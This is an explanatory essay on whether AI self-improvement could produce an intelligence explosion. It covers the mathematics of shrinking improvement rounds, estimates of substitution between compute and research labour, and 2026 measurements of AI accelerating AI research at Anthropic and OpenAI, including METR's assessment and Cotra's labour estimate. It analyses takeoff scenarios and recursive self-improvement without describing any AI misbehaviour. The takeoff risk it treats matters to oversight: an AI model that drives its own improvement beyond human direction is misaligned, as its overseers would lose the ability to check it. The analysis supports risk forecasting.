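If the rounds' durations add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can end before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, capability never passes a fixed level, however many rounds there are. But if the durations have a finite sum and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and capability passes every level within it.

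The table shows how long a number of rounds would take if the first took a year.

| Length of each round, in years | 10 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | just under 2 years | just under 2 years | just under 2 years |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... | 2.9 years | 7.5 years | 14.4 years |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, ... | 10 years | 1,000 years | 1,000,000 years |

In the first row, capability would become infinite at two years even if each round added only one unit, but in the other two rows it would never become infinite, however much each round added.

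Growth can still be faster than exponential when rounds have a fixed length. If dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time in years, continuous improvement makes A infinite after one year. If improvement instead comes in yearly rounds that each add A² to A, then A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Each round multiplies A by more than the last, but A is finite on every date. The average time A takes to double also falls, from a year in the first round to about a month in the fifth. Shrinking doubling times therefore don't show that A will become infinite by some date.

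In equations of the form dA/dt = kA^p, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. If dA/dt = A log A, growth is faster than exponential, but A never reaches infinity in finite time. Such cases are rare among continuous equations, but they are the norm when each round of improvement has a minimum length.

We can also infer little about a process's speed from whether it would reach infinity. Ord compares two loops. In one, round n takes 1/n as long as the first round and multiplies capability A by 2^A. In the other, round n takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second loop reaches infinity in finite time. But if the first round takes a year, the second loop needs about a century to get there, while the first loop, starting from A = 1, reaches a number with 620 digits in 25 months.

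Hutter repeats an argument about ever faster computers that meets both conditions, because each doubling in speed takes half as long as the last. Ord traces it to a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, who also devised Solomonoff induction. The roboticist Hans Moravec later worked out how quickly the computers must improve for growth to become infinite in a finite time. If generation n is n times as fast as the first, the rounds shrink too slowly, but if it is n² times as fast, they shrink quickly enough.

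Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds of self-improvement can become arbitrarily short in practice. A minimum length would prevent capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it would not necessarily prevent a fast takeoff. Suppose each round makes AI 20% more capable, the first takes 26 weeks, and each later one is 10% shorter. Without a minimum, capability would become infinite after 260 weeks. If no round can take less than a week, rounds stop getting shorter after about 250 weeks, when AI is about 285 times as capable as at the start. After that, capability grows exponentially, by a factor of about 13,000 a year.

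Ord thinks progress could plausibly start at a human pace, accelerate while the rounds get shorter, continue exponentially at a machine pace, and finally level off. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said that self-improvement probably would not cause an intelligence explosion. But he warns in his paper that even a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year.

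### What fills a round

How long a round of improvement takes depends on what is being improved. Editing the software around a model takes seconds and training a new model takes months, but Ord estimates that designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. More capable AI can shorten some parts of that work far more than others.

| Part of a round | How AI could shorten it | What still takes time |
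|---|---|---|
| Choosing ideas and writing code | Thinking faster, with many copies at once | Any checks that people insist on |
| Experiments | Designing smaller tests and stopping failures early | Running the remaining tests on a limited number of chips |
| Training a model | Finding more efficient methods | The run itself |
| Making new chips | Improving designs and factory processes | Building factories and making the chips |
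| Tests in the physical world | Choosing better tests and simulating some of them | Waiting for materials, machines or people to respond |

Once AI has shortened the thinking, the rest of the round determines most of its length. If a six-month round consists of four months of thinking and coding and two months of training, an AI that does the first part in a day cuts the round to two months and a day. Making that AI a thousand times faster would save less than a day.

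In an earlier Forethought report, Eth and Davidson identify two main obstacles to a software-only intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms accelerate progress while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Training takes months, and the chips can run only a limited number of experiments at once. They argue that there are plausible ways around both obstacles. For example, AI could make training faster, which would shorten the next round of training. Ord expects these speedups to stop at some minimum training time. A company may also prefer not to shorten its rounds. If training becomes twice as efficient, the company can finish in half the time or train a better model in the same time, and competition may favour the better model.

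Loops that need no training can run much faster, but they may soon run out of improvements. Ord doubts that an agent could get very far by redesigning the software around a model that never changes. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for a similar reason. If a program uses only half a chip's capacity, AI can make it at most twice as fast, however clever the AI is.

Fast and slow loops run at the same time, so the slowest does not hold up all the others. Engineers can improve an agent's tools every day while a training run continues and a factory makes the next chips. The speed of takeoff depends on how much the fast loops can improve AI before they need something from the slow ones. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

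### Whether researchers can replace compute

If AI makes researchers abundant but the supply of chips stays fixed, progress depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. Researchers and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

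A standard formula combines compute, K, and research labour, L, into a single measure of research effort:

```
effort = [ ½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ ]^(1/ρ),   where ρ = 1 − 1/σ
```

Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) uses this formula to find how much faster AI software could improve with unlimited labour and no additional compute.

| σ | Greatest possible speed-up |
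|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Even the speed-up in the table would not last, because ideas get harder to find while research effort can no longer grow.

According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, if σ is above 1, a software-only explosion requires only the growth equation's condition that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. A fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

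Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labor, from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They examined how research compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. They found a σ of 2.58, which made compute and labor look like strong substitutes.

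They then made one change to the model, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory could run at the size of its largest AI models. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

An invented laboratory shows how the same facts can support both results.

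| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost of a researcher | $1 million | $1 million |
| Price of a unit of compute | $1,000 | $100 |
| Research compute per researcher | 1,000 units | 40,000 units |
| Compute for one full-size experiment | 1,000 units | 40,000 units |
| Cost of one full-size experiment | $1 million | $4 million |

Compute became ten times cheaper, and the laboratory bought 40 times as much per researcher, which gives a σ of 1.6 and makes compute look like a good substitute for labour. But σ is zero if we count full-size experiments instead, because the laboratory still paid for one per researcher even though each became four times as expensive. That makes experiments look indispensable to researchers. Real laboratories followed the same broad pattern, because the size of training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell.

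The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments show what will work in large models. If they do, raw compute is the right measure. If only experiments near full size are informative, the right measure is the number of those experiments. Better algorithms do not increase that number if they improve the efficiency of experiments and training equally. The second version of the model allows researchers to learn from smaller experiments but assumes that they never get better at it. A very capable AI might get better at it, which would loosen the limit on experiments.

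The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory used a third as much for research as for training every year. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, although the second version is supposed to measure how laboratories chose that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments, which would be nine times as much as for final training runs. The same error every year would not change the estimates of σ, but a ratio that shifted over the decade could change them a lot.

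The result that favours an explosion is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, across the threshold. Using only data from 2020 onwards, they got 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham and colleagues in calling the findings inconclusive. The group suggests asking research managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

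Davidson accepts that compute could become a bottleneck but expects it to matter mainly late in an explosion. Forethought's paper gives several reasons why estimates from other industries, which usually put σ below 1, may mislead.

- They come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while an explosion could change it by many powers of ten.
- They count extra workers but not more intelligent ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one.
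- Twice as efficient an algorithm allows twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the number of experiments can grow on a fixed stock of chips.

The third reason fails if only experiments near full size count. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the world could run fewer of these experiments, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. This is good evidence that full-size experiments are not essential, but it is weaker evidence for a leading laboratory, whose share of the world's chips may have grown. Davidson thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, and he tentatively puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in under a year without more hardware at 10% to 40%.

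The value of σ may also change during an explosion. Whitfill has noted that if it fell below 1, progress could accelerate for a while and then fizzle out.

Some research tasks may also remain beyond AI for a time, and the people doing them would then slow the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as many tasks that all contribute to the result. By its formula and preferred values, unlimited AI labour could raise research output about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90%. An explosion requires AI to take over the remaining tasks quickly, or people become the bottleneck. AI must also become more efficient quickly, because a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

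Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and efficiency was usually the weaker of the two. The model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for experiments and training. If that compute is also a bottleneck, the chance of an explosion would be lower than 49%.

### What slower growth in compute would do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes the opposite, that compute, not labour, limits research. It measures AI ability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months, while the compute that companies used also grew exponentially.

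In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and progress in algorithms depends on the compute for experiments. If ideas get harder to find at a steady rate, the growth of algorithms settles at λ/β times the growth of compute. The growth of the horizon is then:

```
s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute
```

Here s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Halving compute growth therefore halves horizon growth. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45%.

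They used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether s is constant. The models in each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. s was roughly constant while training compute varied about 10,000-fold, with some levelling off among the largest models.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections from September 2025, under which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the levelling off in the test is real, even week-long tasks at 50% reliability would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

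This forecast is not evidence against a software-only explosion, because the model assumes that one cannot happen. In the model, AI researchers cannot speed up algorithmic progress, however many or capable they are. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and regard the model as valid only until such an explosion begins. The model is most useful as a forecast of what would happen if compute is the bottleneck.

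Training compute could hold AI back even if algorithms improved rapidly. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. With T at 10 and A at 100, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, while doubling T raises capability to 400. Many past algorithmic improvements worked best in large models, but this may be because companies were building ever larger models and looked for methods that suited them. If chips had been scarce, researchers might have found different methods.

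Compute is also unlikely to stay fixed for long. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data centres. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop, which could produce acceleration even if software alone could not. This loop is slower because each round includes construction and manufacturing.

### The 2011 replies to the sceptics

In 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg asked an email list what would most limit the speed at which intelligence can amplify itself. The candidates were economic growth, investment, slow experiments, complex software, hardware, bandwidth, and signal travel time. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) argued that none of these would prevent an explosion, which they defined as a rise in intelligence from human level to 100 or 1,000 times that level. They counted the explosion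 as starting when an AI able to understand its own design begins work in an AI laboratory.

Their reply about money has held up best. They expected governments and companies to invest heavily once human-level AI was in sight, and companies began spending enormous sums even sooner. But money cannot remove every obstacle to building data centres. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

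Loosemore and Goertzel's replies on bandwidth and signal delays still look sound for the speed of a single mind. Neurons exchange signals about once a millisecond. Electronics is so much faster that a machine could think perhaps 1,000 times as fast as a brain before either limit mattered. They also dismissed the objection that intelligence needs a quantum computer. That objection has become very hard to defend now that language models do research-level mathematics on ordinary chips.

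They were partly right about hardware. They worried that if the first human-level AI needed a supercomputer, its owners could make hundreds of copies but not a million, which would slow the start of the explosion. Training a leading model takes a vast number of chips, but running one copy takes far fewer, so a company that can train such a model can also run a great many copies. However, the chips running those copies can't be used for experiments, so the shortage now limits experiments instead of the number of copies.

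Their answer to software complexity was that an AI could leave its software unchanged and move to faster hardware. That answer is weak if speed matters, because new hardware takes some of the longest rounds. They also mentioned AI's skill at programming, which is now a much better answer.

The reply about slow experiments is the least convincing. Loosemore and Goertzel granted that some physical processes, such as growing a silicon crystal, might take a fixed time, but thought a clever AI might get the same information from a much quicker test. They added that laboratories complain about the shortage of good scientists, not about slow physical processes. They argued that it would be a strange coincidence if research had reached both limits at once.

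A well-run laboratory is limited by both researchers and experiments. It hires researchers and buys equipment until another dollar spent on either would bring the same progress. If researchers then become almost free, experiments immediately become the main constraint. The laboratory may still find faster ways to experiment, but we can't infer how much faster from today's shortage of scientists. Loosemore and Goertzel predict that an AI at 1,000 times human level might bring a thousand years of new science in one year, but they explicitly assume that the speed of physical experiments would not limit progress.

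## How far AI already speeds up AI research

In 2026 the leading AI companies began to publish detailed figures on AI's role in their own research. These figures measure how much work AI systems do, how productive each researcher is, and how quickly new models improve. AI could write nearly all of a company's code without making its researchers much more productive if they had never spent much of their time coding. More productive researchers might speed up progress only slightly if they had to wait for chips to run their experiments.

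### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and doesn't account for quality.

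Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. When AlphaEvolve worked on code that Google's specialists had already refined, it cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

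In another test, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Suppose the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the strong one would answer 80% correctly if it trained on the right answers. If the strong model learns from the weak one instead and reaches 70%, the method has closed half the gap. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

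A model's choice of what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions at which a researcher took an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

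Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had gone astray, so this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. If researchers went astray in one decision out of five, then by these figures Claude would have the better idea about 29% of the time overall.

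People have also become a constraint. Claude now writes code faster than Anthropic's staff can review it, and the company has more new ideas and tools than it can pursue.

### Agent hours at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure adds up the running time of agents working in parallel, including those that other agents launch. Three agents that each spend eight hours on the same bad idea would count as three workdays.

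OpenAI's data on finished tasks are more informative. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since records began in January 2025. But OpenAI's compute had also grown significantly, so the increase can't be credited to AI agents alone.

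### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Cunningham and colleagues thought this figure was very likely too high, and Anthropic also expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

There is good reason to distrust such answers. In an experiment in early 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks software developers could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but developers may still misjudge how much AI helps them. METR later found that it couldn't repeat the experiment because developers were too attached to their AI tools, so the best method of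 measuring how useful the tools are has become harder to apply as they have improved.

People can also misjudge the value of a speed-up they have measured correctly. In METR's May 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Suppose an engineer uses AI to make a chart in one hour instead of ten. If the chart is worth only half an hour of the engineer's usual work, the engineer has lost half an hour despite making the chart ten times as fast.

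Survey design can add further errors. METR's May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had used the survey to argue that the danger from automated research was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion but thought the survey gave it little support.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the productivity gain from the eightfold rise in code instead of from people's impressions. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI has not sped up the other half of their work, a standard economic formula gives:

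```
gain = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding)
     = 8^0.5  ≈  2.8
```

The formula assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly and that a line of code is worth as much as before. If AI-written code takes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the gain falls to about 2. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone was 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagreed.

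Other estimates from the first half of 2026 were lower. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. After Anthropic reported its survey, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast.

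### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Counts of code and agent hours measure the inputs to research, whereas METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how quickly the company's models have improved as a result. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

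METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. The data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try those models itself.

The main published measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

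The baseline for this comparison runs from March 2024 to October 2025, according to both Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Some other accounts use a shorter period. The Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, compares the pace with a year earlier, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares it with the previous twelve months.

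The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understate what its models could do, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

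The tasks also favour AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, and that it is uncertain how well the findings apply to more complex work. Self-improvement loops also work best on tasks with clear answers, so a company could double its pace on those tasks while its models improved more slowly at choosing research directions.

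Anthropic had independently reached a similar estimate. The public version of its August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

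METR also found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Lorica reports this as a finding about the next year. It concerns Anthropic with all its resources growing, so it doesn't establish that software progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind that finding, because Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the public version. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it withheld confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

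### What caused the acceleration

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, then without AI's extra help it would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

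Progress in AI models had sped up once before, and AI is very unlikely to have been the cause. Matheus Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, cites Epoch AI's finding that the best models' rate of improvement on its index nearly doubled in 2024. Popst estimates that this was at least 18 months before coding agents became good enough to help researchers. Popst suspects that the speedup was temporary and came from companies rapidly scaling up new training methods from a very small base.

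The forum post *METR Time Horizons* applies the same explanation to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. It predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this stage used a sizeable share of compute. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold and raise its total by only 9%. Once the share reaches half, another tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5.

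Such a shift could speed up progress for a while even if total training compute grew no faster than before, so METR's finding about training compute does not rule it out by itself. METR saw figures for each type of training, so it may have had good grounds for discounting this explanation, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80% estimate.

Most of METR's baseline comes after the 2024 acceleration, so that acceleration cannot simply account for the new one. Epoch AI's more recent data also show fast progress. The best score on its index rose about 14 points a year over the two years to September 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend.

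Unreleased models strengthen the case for acceleration. Mowshowitz argues that a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared could explain the public models alone, with no change in the rate before or after. Recent internal models fit that explanation less well, and including them raises the estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had usually estimated.

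Kaplan's statement fits METR's view that training compute did not drive the acceleration. It is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's estimate that algorithms have improved by only about 30% a year since 2018, though that estimate excludes training models to reason at length. If outsiders have overestimated training compute, they have also underestimated how much algorithms have improved, and Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration is easier to meet than they assumed.

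But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it for experiments. OpenAI's experience in August supports this. When the company restricted work on its newest model, Astra, the compute devoted to that class of model fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models used about 85% of the freed compute, which suggests that researchers had plenty of experiments waiting for it.

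Measurements of model capability also lag, because faster research can show up in them only after it has produced a better model, as METR (2026) pointed out in a July note. The scores METR examined in October therefore reflect help that AI gave researchers in earlier months, when the available models were weaker.

### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

Ajeya Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves far more, perhaps tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

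1. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If each used to supply half the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Better algorithms come from both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour. Going 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
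3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need ever more help just to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10.

A tenfold increase here means that each researcher gets through ten days of thinking, reading and coding in a day. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate one another's work. Cotra considers the figure very uncertain, but asks how soon such a speed-up could lead to superintelligence if it compounds.

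The table applies the first two steps to the range of results METR considered possible. The assumptions are the same as in the examples above: algorithms used to supply between half and two-thirds of the growth, and AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace of algorithmic progress | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
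| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

The low end of the result is close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5, which is based on the amount of code. Uncertainty about the overall pace therefore matters more than the details of Cotra's argument. Kaplan's statement would lower the figures somewhat: if algorithms previously supplied 90% of the growth, doubling the pace would take only 2.1 times the algorithmic progress and about 4.5 times the labour.

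If labour and compute are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.67, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take about 42 times the labour. Nobody at Anthropic reports anything close to that. If METR's estimate is right and AI is the main cause, then either researchers can make up fairly well for a shortage of experiments or AI is also making the experiments more efficient.

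The allowance for harder ideas is the least certain part of the argument. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient in an ordinary year and that the research needed for each further doubling rises in proportion. On those assumptions, after six months at 2.5 times the old pace, algorithms would be about 2.3 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. Keeping up that pace would then take over 30 times the labour instead of 10 times. But the allowance could be close to zero if AI has opened up new kinds of ideas that are still easy to find.

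Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from the company's internal models, which agrees well with the calculation. This is weak support, because self-reports of this kind have misled researchers before. The company could get stronger evidence by giving randomly chosen teams a new model some weeks before the others and comparing how many improvements each team got into the next training run.

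### How little the data show about a ceiling

A year of faster progress is almost no evidence of how far the improvement can go. Suppose a ceiling on capability slows progress in proportion to the fraction of that ceiling already reached. Models would now be improving about 10% more slowly than with no ceiling if the ceiling were ten times the present level, and 0.1% more slowly if it were a thousand times the present level. METR's estimate could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so it is too imprecise to distinguish these cases.

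In June, Anthropic wrote that its capability measures had all followed the same curve and that it had "not yet seen that curve bend". But such a curve doesn't bend noticeably until the system is a good part of the way to its ceiling.

When scores do level off, the test may be too easy to show further progress. On SWE-bench, models went from solving a few per cent of the problems to nearly all of them in two years, leaving later models little room to improve. METR found that Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

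People chose the research directions throughout the period these records cover, so nobody has yet observed how the loop behaves without human direction. If AI took over those choices, progress might speed up because agents would no longer wait for instructions, or it might stall because they ran thousands of well-executed experiments that were not worth running. Anthropic's 127 strong decisions are a better guide to what would happen than its share of AI-written code, because that share is already near its maximum. A model that regularly improved on those decisions would be ready to take over much of the work people still do.

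## How these assumptions change a takeoff forecast

A takeoff forecast depends on two things that the records from 2026 leave open: whether each gain brings the next one sooner, and how far improvement can go. With two broad answers to each, there are four cases. Adding a ceiling, C, to the growth equation shows how they differ:

```
dA/dt = k A^p (1 − A/C)
```

Capability, A, starts at 1, or roughly human level. The factor in brackets is close to 1 while A is far below the ceiling and shrinks towards zero as A approaches it. In the table, p is 1.5 if returns speed progress up and 0.5 if they slow it down. In each case, k is set so that A would double in the first year without a ceiling.

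| Returns | Ceiling | Time to reach 2 | Time to reach 3.6 | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed progress up | 4 | 1.6 years | 3.8 years | Never |
| Slow progress down | 4 | 1.6 years | 6.1 years | Never |
| Speed progress up | 1,000,000 | 1 year | 1.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Slow progress down | 1,000,000 | 1 year | 2.2 years | 74 years |
| Speed progress up | None | 1 year | 1.6 years | 3.3 years |

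If the ceiling is 4, AI ends up somewhat better than people but never superintelligent, whether returns speed progress up or slow it down. Accelerating returns only bring it close to the ceiling about two years sooner. If the ceiling is a million, the returns matter much more. AI becomes a thousand times as capable in a little over three years if they speed progress up, but takes most of a human lifetime if they slow it down.

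With accelerating returns, the far ceiling barely changes the early path, delaying the thousandfold gain by less than an hour. Without the ceiling, A would become infinite after about three years and five months, and with it, A reaches 900,000 about a day later. A minimum generation time would stretch out the last part of both curves, as in the earlier example of ten doublings.

A ceiling near human level could still allow large changes, because AI of a fixed ability keeps getting cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, assumes that the computing cost of a given AI task falls fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

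### Bostrom's ratio

In Bostrom's 2014 model, the speed of improvement equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, and the inputs are judgements, not measurements. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists Bostrom's view of each route to greater intelligence. He thinks better diets have steeply diminishing returns, for example, while AI algorithms might have very low recalcitrance if only one key insight is missing. The ratio has no explicit ceiling, though recalcitrance that rose without limit would act as one.

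The model's turning point is "crossover", after which a system's own work contributes more to its improvement than work by others does. Bostrom expected optimisation power to grow ever faster after crossover, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though a slow one was possible.

The guide gives a reason to doubt that crossover would come soon after human-level AI. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives barely any sooner. A company reaches crossover only when its products do a large part of its own work.

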